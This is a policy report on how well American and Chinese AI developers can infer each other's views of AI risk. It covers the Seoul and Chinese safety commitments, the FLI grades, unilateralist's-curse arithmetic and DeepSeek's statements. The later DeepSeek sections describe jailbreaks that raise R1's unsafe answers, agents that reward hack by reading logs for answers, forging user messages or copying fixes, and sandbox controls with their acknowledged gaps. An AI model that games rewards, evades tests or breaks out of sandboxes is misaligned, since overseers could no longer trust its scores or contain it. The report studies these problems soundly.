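# How well Chinese and American AI developers can read each other's views of AI risk

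## What it takes to know another developer's view of AI risk

Companies in the United States and China build the most capable general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek. These models write text and computer code, and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. A model at or near the highest capability of its time is called a frontier model. Before a company releases one, it has to judge how dangerous the model is. It considers whether the model could help an amateur make a pathogen or a criminal break into a hospital's network. It also considers whether the model might act in ways its developers or users can't direct or stop, which is known as loss of control. No single authority makes these judgments for both countries. Each developer makes its own, mostly in private, and is affected by the judgments the others make.

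The main American developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta, and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. China has more developers, and the list changes faster. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from CNAS, a Washington think tank that regards Chinese AI as a security threat, counts seven leading Chinese developers. Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Baidu and Tencent are large internet companies, while DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi), MiniMax and Zhipu (GLM), also called Z.ai, are younger firms. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, when its cheap and capable model caused the chipmaker Nvidia to lose almost $600 billion in value in a day, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s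 AI runs on American chips*.

Most of the Chinese companies release their best models with open weights, which means that anyone can download, run and modify the trained model, and nobody can recall it. The leading American models are closed. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in late November 2026 the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on a widely used capability index, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. According to 80,000 Hours, Chinese models lag by about six and a half months.

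### Risk judgments

A developer's *risk judgment* is what it concludes, on its own evidence, about how likely and how severe the harm from a system is. This judgment is hard for outsiders to know, in large part because the evidence is mostly internal, such as test results on unreleased versions, transcripts in which a model misbehaved, or the opinion of a biologist the company hired for a week. A rival across the Pacific sees neither this evidence nor the meetings in which the company reaches its conclusion. Even an employee may struggle to say what the company as a whole thinks, because a safety team and a chief executive can look at the same results and disagree. The conclusion that matters to a rival is the one the company acted on.

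How much danger a company will accept is separate from how likely it thinks an accident is. Two developers may both put the chance of a serious accident at 1%, yet one may release the model while the other waits. The views of a government or a famous professor are also no substitute for those of companies in the same country.

So a rival has to infer the developer's judgment from what the developer says, what it does, and how its models behave in tests.

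A developer's own statements are the only evidence that directly addresses what it believes about AI risk. Some companies publish a safety framework, a document that sets risk thresholds and states what the company will do when a model reaches them. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Some also issue a system card with each new model, which reports its tests, risks and safeguards. Executives give interviews and sign pledges. A rival can learn from these sources which harms a developer thinks about, what reasons it gives and occasionally what probability it assigns. It is harder to tell whether the developer means what it says, because investors, regulators and customers also read these statements, and each gives the developer a motive to shade them. A company can play down danger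 to protect a launch, or play it up because a warning that a model is too powerful to release also advertises the model. A developer that publishes nothing about risk may have found none, may never have looked, or may have kept its findings private.

A company gives up more by acting cautiously than by talking about caution. A staged release, in which a company gives access in steps and assesses risk between them, forgoes revenue and lets competitors catch up, so a rival has some reason to believe the caution is real. But a release decision also reflects everything else the company wants or lacks. Tom's Hardware relays a Reuters report that Zhipu has delayed its releases. The reported cause was reduced access to advanced chips, but to an American developer the delay might look like second thoughts about safety. Open releases are just as ambiguous, and a low estimate of the danger is only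 one possible explanation for them. They bring in little money (80,000 Hours puts the combined earnings of China's six leading AI companies at about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn), so the companies presumably want something else from them, such as users or a reputation.

A company can test another developer's model without that developer's cooperation, at least if the weights are open. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model's practical knowledge of dangerous biology. The score was only 1.2 percentage points below that of OpenAI's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), and models from DeepSeek and Moonshot performed comparably. An American company can therefore find out fairly precisely what a Chinese model can do. A Chinese company can learn less about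 the strongest American models, because outsiders can use them only through an interface that the developer controls.

Even a perfect test of a model would show only how it behaves, and its developer's view of the risk would still have to be inferred. CNAS repeats a US government finding from September 2025 that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. That finding is consistent with DeepSeek having known this and thought it tolerable, having known it and worried, or never having run such a test. Bengio and colleagues also report that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use. This makes test results weaker evidence even about behaviour.

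Asking a model about AI risk does not reliably reveal its developer's view. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares more than 200 models' estimates of existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. Models from Chinese developers gave somewhat higher figures than American ones, with an odds ratio of 1.25, enough to raise an answer of 10% to about 12%. This difference is not good evidence that Chinese developers worry more, because a model's answer may reflect its training text more than its developer's conclusions. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that laboratories in both countries do the first stage of training largely on the same, mostly Western, internet.

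Four barriers make this harder between China and the United States than between two companies in California. Much of what Chinese developers write appears only in Chinese, some of it on platforms such as WeChat that, according to Qian, block foreign crawlers. Political limits on speech, tighter in China, discourage company staff from saying anything that might embarrass the authorities, so a foreign reader cannot easily tell whether staff agree with the authorities or are just being cautious. The most revealing results are kept secret, because tests of a model's skill in cyberattacks or bioweapons involve national security as well as trade secrets. The people who make these judgments also have little contact with each other. Bengio and colleagues list Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI among their industry reviewers but no Chinese developer, although two professors from Tsinghua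 University in Beijing served as senior advisers.

### The unilateralist's curse

A developer needs to know what its rivals have concluded because any one of them can act without the rest. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty nations, each able to cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it. One estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, and the temperature drops for everybody. No nation is selfish, and each makes an honest estimate with some error in it, but the one that errs most towards optimism decides for all twenty. This problem, the unilateralist's curse, gets worse as more nations are able to act, because it becomes more likely that at least one will err far enough to go ahead.

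The unilateralist's curse also applies to publishing the weights of a frontier model, because one developer can do it alone. The problem is worse because nobody can undo the release.

Suppose that five developers consider the same release. Its true value to the world, V, is −1, on a scale where anything below zero means net harm. Nobody knows V. Each developer forms an estimate equal to V plus a random error. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A developer releases if its estimate comes out above 0. Let F be the cumulative distribution function of the error, that is, the probability that the error falls below a given number. One developer then rightly holds back with probability F(−V), here F(1) = 0.841. The chance that at least one of N developers releases is

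P = 1 − [F(−V)]ᴺ

A single developer makes the mistake about 16% of the time. With five of them, somebody makes it about 58% of the time.

If n developers share independent estimates and act on the average, the error of that average has a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.71 for two developers, 0.58 for three and 0.45 for five. If three developers in one country pool their estimates and two in the other country do the same, the group of three has a 4.2% chance of releasing wrongly and the group of two has a 7.9% chance.

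| Arrangement | Working | Chance that somebody releases |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer acts alone | 1 − 0.841⁵ | 58% |
| Three pool in one country, two in the other | 1 − (0.958 × 0.921) | 12% |
| All five pool | 1 − F(√5) | 1.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from developers talking to others in their own country, but the remaining 12% risk is nine times what it would be if the Chinese and American groups could read each other's views. Pooling also rarely stops a good release. When a release has a true value of +1, five developers who pool would go ahead 98.7% of the time.

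Developers also don't need to exchange everything. Bostrom and colleagues suggest a norm under which each party acts only if it judges that a majority of those able to act would vote in favour. If each of the five could predict correctly which way the other four leaned, and all followed the majority, the chance of the bad release would be about 3%. Each would need only a yes or a no from its rivals, not their test data or exact numbers, and an outsider might hope to work out that much from system cards and test scores. When the predictions are poor, the norm still helps somewhat if the optimists realise they are optimists, but a developer that imagines everyone shares its view won't realise this.

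A developer that cannot read any other developer's view can only set a higher threshold for its own estimate before releasing. A sensible bidder at an auction similarly bids below her own valuation, because winning would suggest that she had overrated the goods. If each of the five released only on an estimate above 1, the chance of the bad release would fall to about 11%, even without any communication. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best threshold rises quickly with the number of parties, from 0.54 for two to 1 for four, assuming that the true values of such initiatives vary around zero as widely as the errors do. But to set the threshold, a developer has to estimate how many others can act, and published counts for China alone range from seven to dozens. Twelve developers acting alone, such as CNAS's seven and the five American companies, would make the bad release 87% of the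 time.

The curse also works in reverse, when one party can spoil what all the others want. If an agreement to slow down works only when every developer keeps to it, the developer with the lowest opinion of the agreement decides whether it survives. That developer may think poorly of the agreement simply because it misreads what the others intend.

### Where the example departs from the two industries

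Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument for the curse but questions how often it applies. He thinks a single city is unlikely to start cooling the planet over the world's objections, because countries negotiate about such plans and share their estimates when they do. He reserves the warning for unlikely but very large disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and gives future AI as an example that combines all three. Ten years later, Bengio and colleagues still describe most AI risk management as voluntary, so the curse still seems to apply to AI. Good national laws would not be enough to remove it, because if every developer deferred to its own government, the most permissive government would decide for all of them.

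The 12% in the table is too favorable to both countries, and the realistic starting point is closer to 58%. The 12% figure applies only if developers within each country combine their estimates, which they do not. They compete for the same customers and engineers, and Qian says Chinese companies have little incentive to share even training data with one another.

The arithmetic depends most on the assumption that developers' errors are independent, which is doubtful. Developers in both countries read the same papers and run the same benchmarks, so they are liable to make the same mistakes. Some may also ask AI models to help them assess risk, which would make their errors more alike, since *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds that forecasting errors correlate highly across models from different organisations. Suppose that the errors of the five developers have a correlation of 0.5 with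 one another. If they act alone, at least one of them releases about 41% of the time, which is less often than if their errors were independent, because they tend to be wrong at the same time. If all five pool their assessments, the figure is about 10%, compared with 1.3% under independence. At a correlation of 1, pooling gains nothing, so a developer benefits most from reading a rival that has looked at something different.

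Pooling also depends on honest reports, because averaging reduces random error but not a shared bias. If all five developers reported their estimates half a point too high, perhaps to reassure their investors, the pooled decision would be wrong about 13% of the time. A rival that knew the size of the bias could subtract it. Usually it would have to guess, and if it were too suspicious, it could dismiss a truthful warning along with the exaggeration.

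The model's last assumption is that every party acts for the common good and that a release has the same value whoever makes it. American and Chinese developers may not agree on that value even with identical evidence about harm. CNAS traces the greatest dangers of Chinese models to the political system that builds and deploys them, so on its view the value of a release depends on who makes it. The value also includes benefits, and a developer could rate a model's risk as high but its benefits as higher.

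Competition makes a developer's decisions an even less reliable guide to its estimate of the risk. A developer that expects a rival to publish a comparable model within six months may reason that holding back would delay the harm by six months at most and lose it the market. It might then release a model that it considers harmful. An observer in the other country could not distinguish that release from one by a developer that had seen no danger.

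## The Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments

A developer could make its risk judgment much easier to read by writing down in advance what would make it stop. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to do this. One of them, Zhipu, was Chinese. The others included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. If they had all kept the promise, Zhipu and its American rivals could have compared limits by reading a few documents.

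### What the companies promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, gives the text of the Seoul commitments. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds beyond which the company considered a risk intolerable, explain how it had chosen them, and give specific examples of situations that would cross them. It would also describe the company's response when a model reached a threshold. The companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risk below the threshold.

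A rival would learn most from the thresholds. If a company publishes a threshold and then releases a model, a rival can infer that the company either judged the model to be below the threshold or broke its commitment.

The commitments are voluntary and contain loopholes. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive detail, though it should then share that information with trusted parties such as its home government. The commitments also cover only models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. Because Chinese models trail the leading American models, a Chinese signatory could argue that none of its models is covered.

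Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, contributed a statement to the UK government press release announcing the commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). He called AI safety a "crucial responsibility" and wrote about aligning AI with human values, but he named no particular harm and gave no indication of how likely he thought one was. The American executives in the same press release were no more specific.

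Other Chinese companies had the chance to sign. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, reports that the creators of the commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit. He does not name the companies or say why they didn't sign, but he doubts that they simply lacked interest. Two of his remarks about a later Chinese document suggest possible reasons. He thinks that ideas about governance last longer in China if people can trace them to Chinese roots, which would make a text from a British and Korean summit awkward to sign. Fixed red lines might also have looked too restrictive at a time when the government wanted to show that it welcomed AI. If either explanation is right, the companies' decisions not to sign had more to do with their position in China than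 with their view of the danger.

Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined the commitments on 7 February 2025, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic, according to the news service MLex (2025). They were promising to publish a framework by the Paris summit the following week.

### What Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI have published

None of the three companies appears to have published a safety framework. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, keeps an index called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists all three among the signatories without one. METR's later review, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, counts twelve published frameworks, none of them Chinese. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* concludes that no Chinese signatory has fulfilled the Seoul commitments.

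Zhipu has confirmed this itself. In spring 2026, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, surveyed developers for its regular grading of their safety practices. Zhipu's reply, printed in FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2026), was "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". FLI wrote that answer as one of its multiple-choice options, so the "yet" is not evidence that a framework is coming.

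There is less evidence on MiniMax and 01.AI, and it is older. METR's lists predate the current version of Anthropic's framework, and FLI grades neither company, so neither source would include a document that either company published in 2026. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* names two MiniMax employees among its contributors, which shows that somebody at MiniMax works on the subject but not what the company has concluded.

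The table compares Zhipu with Anthropic, whose framework FLI's reviewers considered the most detailed. Most entries come from FLI's index and the companies' replies to its survey.

| Seoul commitment | Anthropic | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Published, now in version 3.0 | None by mid-2026 |
| I. Assess risks before release | Tests for autonomous AI research and scheming | Grade of F for risk assessment |
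| II. Set thresholds and explain them | Named thresholds, with little on how it set them | None published |
| III. Keep risks below the thresholds | Filters against misuse | Filters and jailbreak prevention, by its own account |
| IV. Stop if that fails | A pause it would consider, depending on competitors | No published policy |
| V. Keep investing in safety | Several research teams | One team of "10+" technical staff |
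| VI. Assign responsibility | A Responsible Scaling Officer | No published governance structure |
| VII. Be transparent | Publishes its framework, withholds some details | Keeps its plan for highly advanced AI internal |
| VIII. Explain the role of outsiders | External reviews of its risk reports | No published account |

In its survey replies, Zhipu reported doing more than its public documents suggest. It said that it could return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within twelve hours, that it had held a live emergency drill in the past year, and that it had a response plan with a named commander and round-the-clock contacts in government agencies. FLI cannot check any of this and assumes that the companies answer truthfully. Even if the replies are true, returning to an earlier version only helps with the service that Zhipu runs itself, not with weights it has already released.

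Zhipu also told FLI that it has a plan for keeping artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe and under control. AGI means AI about as capable as people across most kinds of mental work. Zhipu has not published the plan, and its stated reason has changed. In the Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025), the company wrote that it preferred not to release the plan because its models had not reached AGI. In 2026 it wrote instead that the field was developing rapidly and that many uncertainties remained about the solutions. The first answer implies that there was no need to publish yet, and the second implies that Zhipu was unsure what to recommend. These answers are the closest Zhipu comes in these sources to stating a view of its own, though neither contains an estimate of risk.

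A Chinese developer can learn more from Anthropic's framework, though less than the Seoul commitments call for. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), Anthropic had thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automating AI research, but said it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". It shared its list of the weapons capabilities that most concerned it only with selected organisations such as the AI Safety Institute. A Chinese company could therefore see what Anthropic worried about, but not exactly what would trigger a response.

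FLI reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all diluted or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some now make a pause conditional on what competitors do. The Seoul commitments contain no exception for what competitors do. Conditional pledges give American companies a practical reason to care what Zhipu thinks. An American company that takes Zhipu's silence as proof that Zhipu would never pause may decide that it needn't pause either.

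Five signatories from outside China also failed to publish a framework. METR counts twelve frameworks, from nine of the eleven American signatories, none of the three Chinese ones, and three of the six from other countries. If the eight companies without a framework were drawn at random from all twenty signatories, there would be about a 5% chance that they included all three Chinese companies. If the six non-American companies without one were drawn at random from the nine non-American signatories, the chance would be 24%. There are too few companies to tell whether being Chinese made the difference or simply being outside the United States.

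### The Chinese commitments of December 2024

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies made separate safety commitments through China's AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry body guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) gives the text and the signatories. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed, as did DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and a subsidiary of ByteDance. Moonshot is on neither this list nor the Seoul one.

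Singer finds similar and sometimes identical wording in the two texts, and he thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese version. In both, companies promise to appoint people responsible for safety, manage risks throughout a model's life, red-team models (deliberately attack them to find their weaknesses), and tell the public what their models can and cannot do. The AIIA commitments are more detailed about protecting data and infrastructure, and they require "appropriate safety measures" for open-source releases, which the Seoul text does not specifically address.

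The AIIA commitments leave out the parts of the Seoul text that would reveal most about how a company judges risk. They contain no thresholds for intolerable risk, no promise to halt and no deadline for publishing a framework. The nearest equivalent is a promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines", but companies don't have to publish those baselines. A company could therefore keep all the commitments without deciding how much help with a pathogen would be too much. For large models, the commitments prioritize tests of reasoning and of performance in fields such as education, healthcare, finance and law. They do not mention weapons.

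Some American observers have nonetheless seen agreement. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) quotes this as a belief to treat with caution. The China Media Project considers the AIIA commitments a perfect example of "imagined convergence". That seems too strong, because much of the Seoul text reappears in them. But Clark's remark is about China as a whole, and the shared text doesn't show what any one company there has concluded.

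The first version touched on loss of control. Its signatories promised to study "uncontrollable elements" in robots and in AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the same ministry, presented a revised version in Shanghai. Secrss' *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) reproduces it in Chinese and English. The new text adds promises to cooperate internationally and to prevent the misuse of AI in high-risk settings, but it no longer contains the phrase about uncontrollable elements.

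The phrase dropped between the two versions gives an American developer little evidence that Chinese companies had stopped worrying about loss of control, especially since a state think tank took the lead in writing the text. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) finds growing concern about loss of control in a document that China's main AI standards body issued in September 2025. That document records the views of technical experts and policy advisers, so it doesn't settle what the companies think.

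Little evidence shows whether the companies kept these promises. CAICT said it would press for results through disclosure and testing. AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was absent from the second round of commitments. A reader commented under the article that the second round was only a plan for future work, and that DeepSeek and other large companies had disclosed in July 2025 how they carried out the first. The reader linked to a CAICT page but didn't say what the companies had disclosed. The revised text gives some support to the reader's account of the second round, because research institutions launched it and it doesn't end with a list of companies.

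CAICT's own tests are more informative. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, reports in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* that CAICT published ratings of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025. It rated one as "controllable risk", three as low risk and nine as medium risk. Other CAICT tests found high risks, but most of those results were anonymous. So China has at least some evidence about the risks of Chinese models that an American developer can't match to a company.

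### The Future of Life Institute's grades

FLI graded nine companies in July 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas. Its staff collected public documents, benchmark results and press reports up to 3 June, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Zhipu, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI replied, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and the French company Mistral did not. Seven experts, one of them based in Beijing, then graded the areas they knew best, and FLI averaged their grades. The overall score runs from 0 to 4.3.

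| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- |
| Zhipu | 0.88 | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | F | D- | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

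The Chinese companies do worst where the grade depends most on documents. In risk assessment, where the reviewers looked for records of dangerous-capability tests, all three got an F. In current harms, which covers safety benchmarks and real incidents, Zhipu and Alibaba came just below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and above Meta and xAI. This pattern would fit Zhipu and Alibaba having done more about safety than they wrote down. But the two areas also measure different dangers. A model can refuse harmful requests on a benchmark even if its developer has never considered whether it could escape human control.

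FLI acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice, since companies control what they disclose. It gave reviewers a summary of Chinese rules along with the evidence, to help those who knew little about China. The reviewers gave Zhipu and Alibaba a little credit for having safety teams, and concluded that the companies' ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than their own leadership. The grades are therefore a reasonable guide to what an outsider can establish about each company, but a much weaker guide to what its managers believe.

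### Whether silence means a lack of concern

How much a developer can infer from a missing framework depends on how often a worried company would publish one. Suppose an American developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival is seriously worried about catastrophic risk. If 90% of worried companies and 40% of unworried ones publish a framework, finding none should lower that estimate to 14%. If the figures are 20% and 5%, the estimate should fall only to 46%.

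These numbers are invented, but the first pair may suit the United States and the second China. American developers normally publish frameworks, and the law increasingly encourages them to. FLI connects the latest round of fuller frameworks to approaching American and European deadlines. No Chinese signatory has published a framework, so an American developer that judges Zhipu by American standards will be far too sure that Zhipu isn't worried. A framework from Zhipu would also be stronger evidence of worry than one from an American company. With these numbers, it would raise the chance that the company is worried to 80%, compared with 69% for an American company.

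A worried Chinese company might have several reasons to stay silent in public. For example, it may talk to its regulators instead. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists Chinese rules from 2023 that require AI providers to report illegal content and misuse to the authorities, and a company that already does this may see little point in a public document. But a company can report illegal content without setting a limit on, say, its models' skill at cyberattacks. The rules may therefore explain why a company keeps a risk judgment private, but they aren't evidence that it has made one.

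Political caution is another possibility. Under the Seoul commitments, companies should take advice from their home governments on thresholds where appropriate, and a Chinese company that announced its own red lines might seem to be pre-empting the government. This can't be the whole explanation, because the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, in 2025. A state laboratory may feel safer publishing one than a private company would.

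Zhipu also has commercial reasons for caution. It listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, becoming the first major Chinese AI developer to go public, according to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. Investors may not welcome a document about when the company would withhold its product. Zhipu also had less reason to please a Western audience after the United States put it on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, in January 2025. A shortage of staff is a weaker excuse, since Magic, a start-up, published a framework.

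The simplest explanation may still be correct. Zhipu may have found little to worry about in its current models, as its 2025 survey reply suggests, or it may not have examined them closely. When asked about its safety research, it described a single team working on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks, although it was also invited to list longer-term work. This suggests that Zhipu takes misuse of its products seriously, but there is much less evidence that it worries about loss of control. For MiniMax and 01.AI, there is too little evidence to choose between the explanations, and a missing document should hardly change an American developer's view of either company.

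A Chinese developer could make the opposite mistake and take an American company's framework as proof that the company is concerned about risk. According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Risk Governance* (2025), xAI's published framework allows for the benefits of releasing a model to outweigh the risks that a benchmark has identified. By 2026, FLI's reviewers had found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and described its thresholds as "effectively non-binding".

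## DeepSeek, a developer that seldom states its view of risk

DeepSeek is probably the best-known Chinese AI developer abroad, and its view of risk is one of the hardest to read. It received the lowest grade of the three Chinese companies in the Future of Life Institute's index and did not answer the survey. It signed the AIIA commitments, which reveal little about what any one signatory thinks. Its main statements about the harm AI could do come from two research papers and one conference appearance.

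| Date | Who spoke | Audience | Harm discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | The team behind the R1 model, under founder Liang Wenfeng | Readers of the journal *Nature* | Misuse |
| November 2025 | Chen Deli, a senior researcher | A government-organised conference in Wuzhen | Lost jobs and social upheaval |
| September 2026 | More than 130 authors, including Liang | Engineers who train AI agents | Agents that cheat or damage the systems they run on |

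### The safety report on R1

The R1 model made DeepSeek famous in January 2025. Eight months later the company published a paper about R1 in *Nature*, with a safety report attached. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) notes that Liang oversaw the paper, which acknowledges that open release brings "potential risks of misuse".

For the safety report, DeepSeek wrote 1,120 test questions, half in Chinese and half in English. They covered 28 subjects, from religious discrimination and gambling to cybercrime and academic ethics. DeepSeek put the questions to R1 and several rival models, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge the answers. It then repeated the questions with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

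| Model | Unsafe answers to plain questions | Unsafe answers with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 9.0% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |

The filter uses a list of keywords to flag suspicious conversations, and another DeepSeek model then checks the answer against eleven rules to determine whether to retract it. But the filter is part of DeepSeek's service and does not come with the weights. Anyone who downloads R1 and runs it without a filter gets the version in the last row, which was twenty times as likely to give an unsafe answer to a jailbreak. DeepSeek advised other developers to add a similar filter. That would help an honest company that builds a product on R1, but it would not stop a criminal from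 running the model without one.

DeepSeek therefore knew by September 2025 that its open model was easy to misuse, and it published the embarrassing figure itself. It is much less clear what it knew when it released the weights. Some of the benchmark results in the safety report date from April 2025, three months after the release, so at least part of the comparison could not have influenced the decision to release. *Nature*'s reviewers may also have wanted a safety section, which would make the section weaker evidence of DeepSeek's own priorities.

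The tests mostly concern harmful things a chatbot might write. An unsafe answer about family ethics counts as much as one about cybercrime. None of the 28 subjects is devoted to biological weapons or to an AI system that escapes its operators' control, although the filter's rules forbid help with weapons and "controlled biochemicals". An American developer can learn from the report how DeepSeek measures misuse, but not how likely DeepSeek thinks a catastrophe is.

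DeepSeek had trouble assessing its American rivals too. When it compared R1's abilities with o1's, it used OpenAI's published scores because, it said, o1 was hard to access from mainland China.

### Chen Deli's warning about jobs

In November 2025 DeepSeek sent Chen Deli to the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, where he appeared with the chief executives of five other Chinese technology companies. TechCentral's *DeepSeek warns of social upheaval from AI* (2025) calls this DeepSeek's first public appearance in almost a year. Chen told the audience he was pessimistic about AI's future impact on humanity.

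The danger he described was unemployment, though the remark sounds like a warning about extinction. According to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Researcher Warns of AI's Long-Term Risks at World Internet Conference*, he expected AI to start replacing some human work within five to ten years and to take over most of it within ten to twenty. Society would then face a "massive challenge", and technology companies would have to act as its defenders. DIGITIMES's *As AI advances, DeepSeek calls for moral accountability* reports that he also wanted companies to disclose which professions were likely to disappear. He was still "extremely positive about the technology", according to Business Today's *DeepSeek returns after year-long silence, researcher warns of AI’s threat* (2025).

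Chen's forecast is relevant to severe risk because AI that could do most human work would be far more capable than R1, and at least one senior person at DeepSeek expects it within twenty years. He could still think such AI would be easy to control. He was also speaking as a researcher on a stage, so DeepSeek may use a different forecast when it decides whether to release a model.

### Agents that DeepSeek does not trust

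DeepSeek's most informative statement about control appears in a paper on computer infrastructure. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes the system in which the company trains and tests its agents. Each agent works in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to let it run code and use tools without affecting anything outside. DeepSeek runs about three million of these sandboxes a day on one unit of the system, according to Zaobao's *DeepSeek披露智能体训练平台 提升效率并降低失控风险*, a Chinese-language news report. DeepSeek concluded from experience that its agents are "not trustworthy", since they can damage file systems, use up shared resources and disrupt other agents' tasks.

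Some agents also cheat. Training rewards a high score, and an agent can sometimes get one without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. It might search the system's logs for leftover answers or forge a message from a user. DeepSeek blocks access to those logs and to internal channels, even for an agent with full administrator rights inside its sandbox. It also gives each task a list of network addresses the agent may contact, so an agent might be able to download software from one public library but not from another.

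DeepSeek admits that these controls solve only part of the problem. They give no general protection against an agent that, say, triggers a bug in the core of the operating system. The company writes that "no single mechanism" can prevent all misbehaviour, and it plans to keep strengthening the system as its models improve. That suggests it doesn't expect better models to behave well without such controls.

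These are small cases of loss of control, and DeepSeek treats them as an engineering problem. The immediate harms are broken servers and scores that no longer measure ability. An American developer would recognise the problem and the literature DeepSeek cites, which includes a 2016 paper on reward hacking whose first author, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic. But the controls are weak evidence of whether DeepSeek fears that a future agent could do serious damage outside the sandbox, because a company that thought this impossible would still want to stop its agents from cheating.

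Some press coverage treated the paper as evidence of the founder's views. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek paper says AI agents are learning reward hacking during training* (2026) calls it Liang's latest paper. Liang is listed last among more than 130 authors, so the paper is better evidence of what DeepSeek's engineers see every day than of what he has concluded.

Xiaomi, a Chinese company that makes phones and the MiMo models, has published a similar finding. It reports in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) that it saw a tendency towards reward hacking in early experiments. Agents that were supposed to repair software would find the published fix and copy it. Xiaomi turned such cases into training examples meant to discourage this behaviour. Chinese developers can evidently admit in public that their agents misbehave, at least in technical language.

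### What a Chinese company can safely say

A Chinese developer must satisfy the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before legally launching a model. According to the China Media Project, the standards that the CAC issued in March 2025 list 31 main risks, headed by violations of "core socialist values" such as undermining national unity. They also require a developer to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. When the China Media Project asked a version of R1 to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, the model named none and instead praised the government's work to preserve traditional cultures.

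DeepSeek's own filter reflects these priorities. It blocks help with weapons, but it also requires answers to follow local policy and forbids predictions likely to cause alarm, such as that the stock market will crash within six months. These rules apply to the chatbot, not to DeepSeek's staff, but the company has an obvious reason to avoid alarming people itself, because it needs the regulator's approval for its next model.

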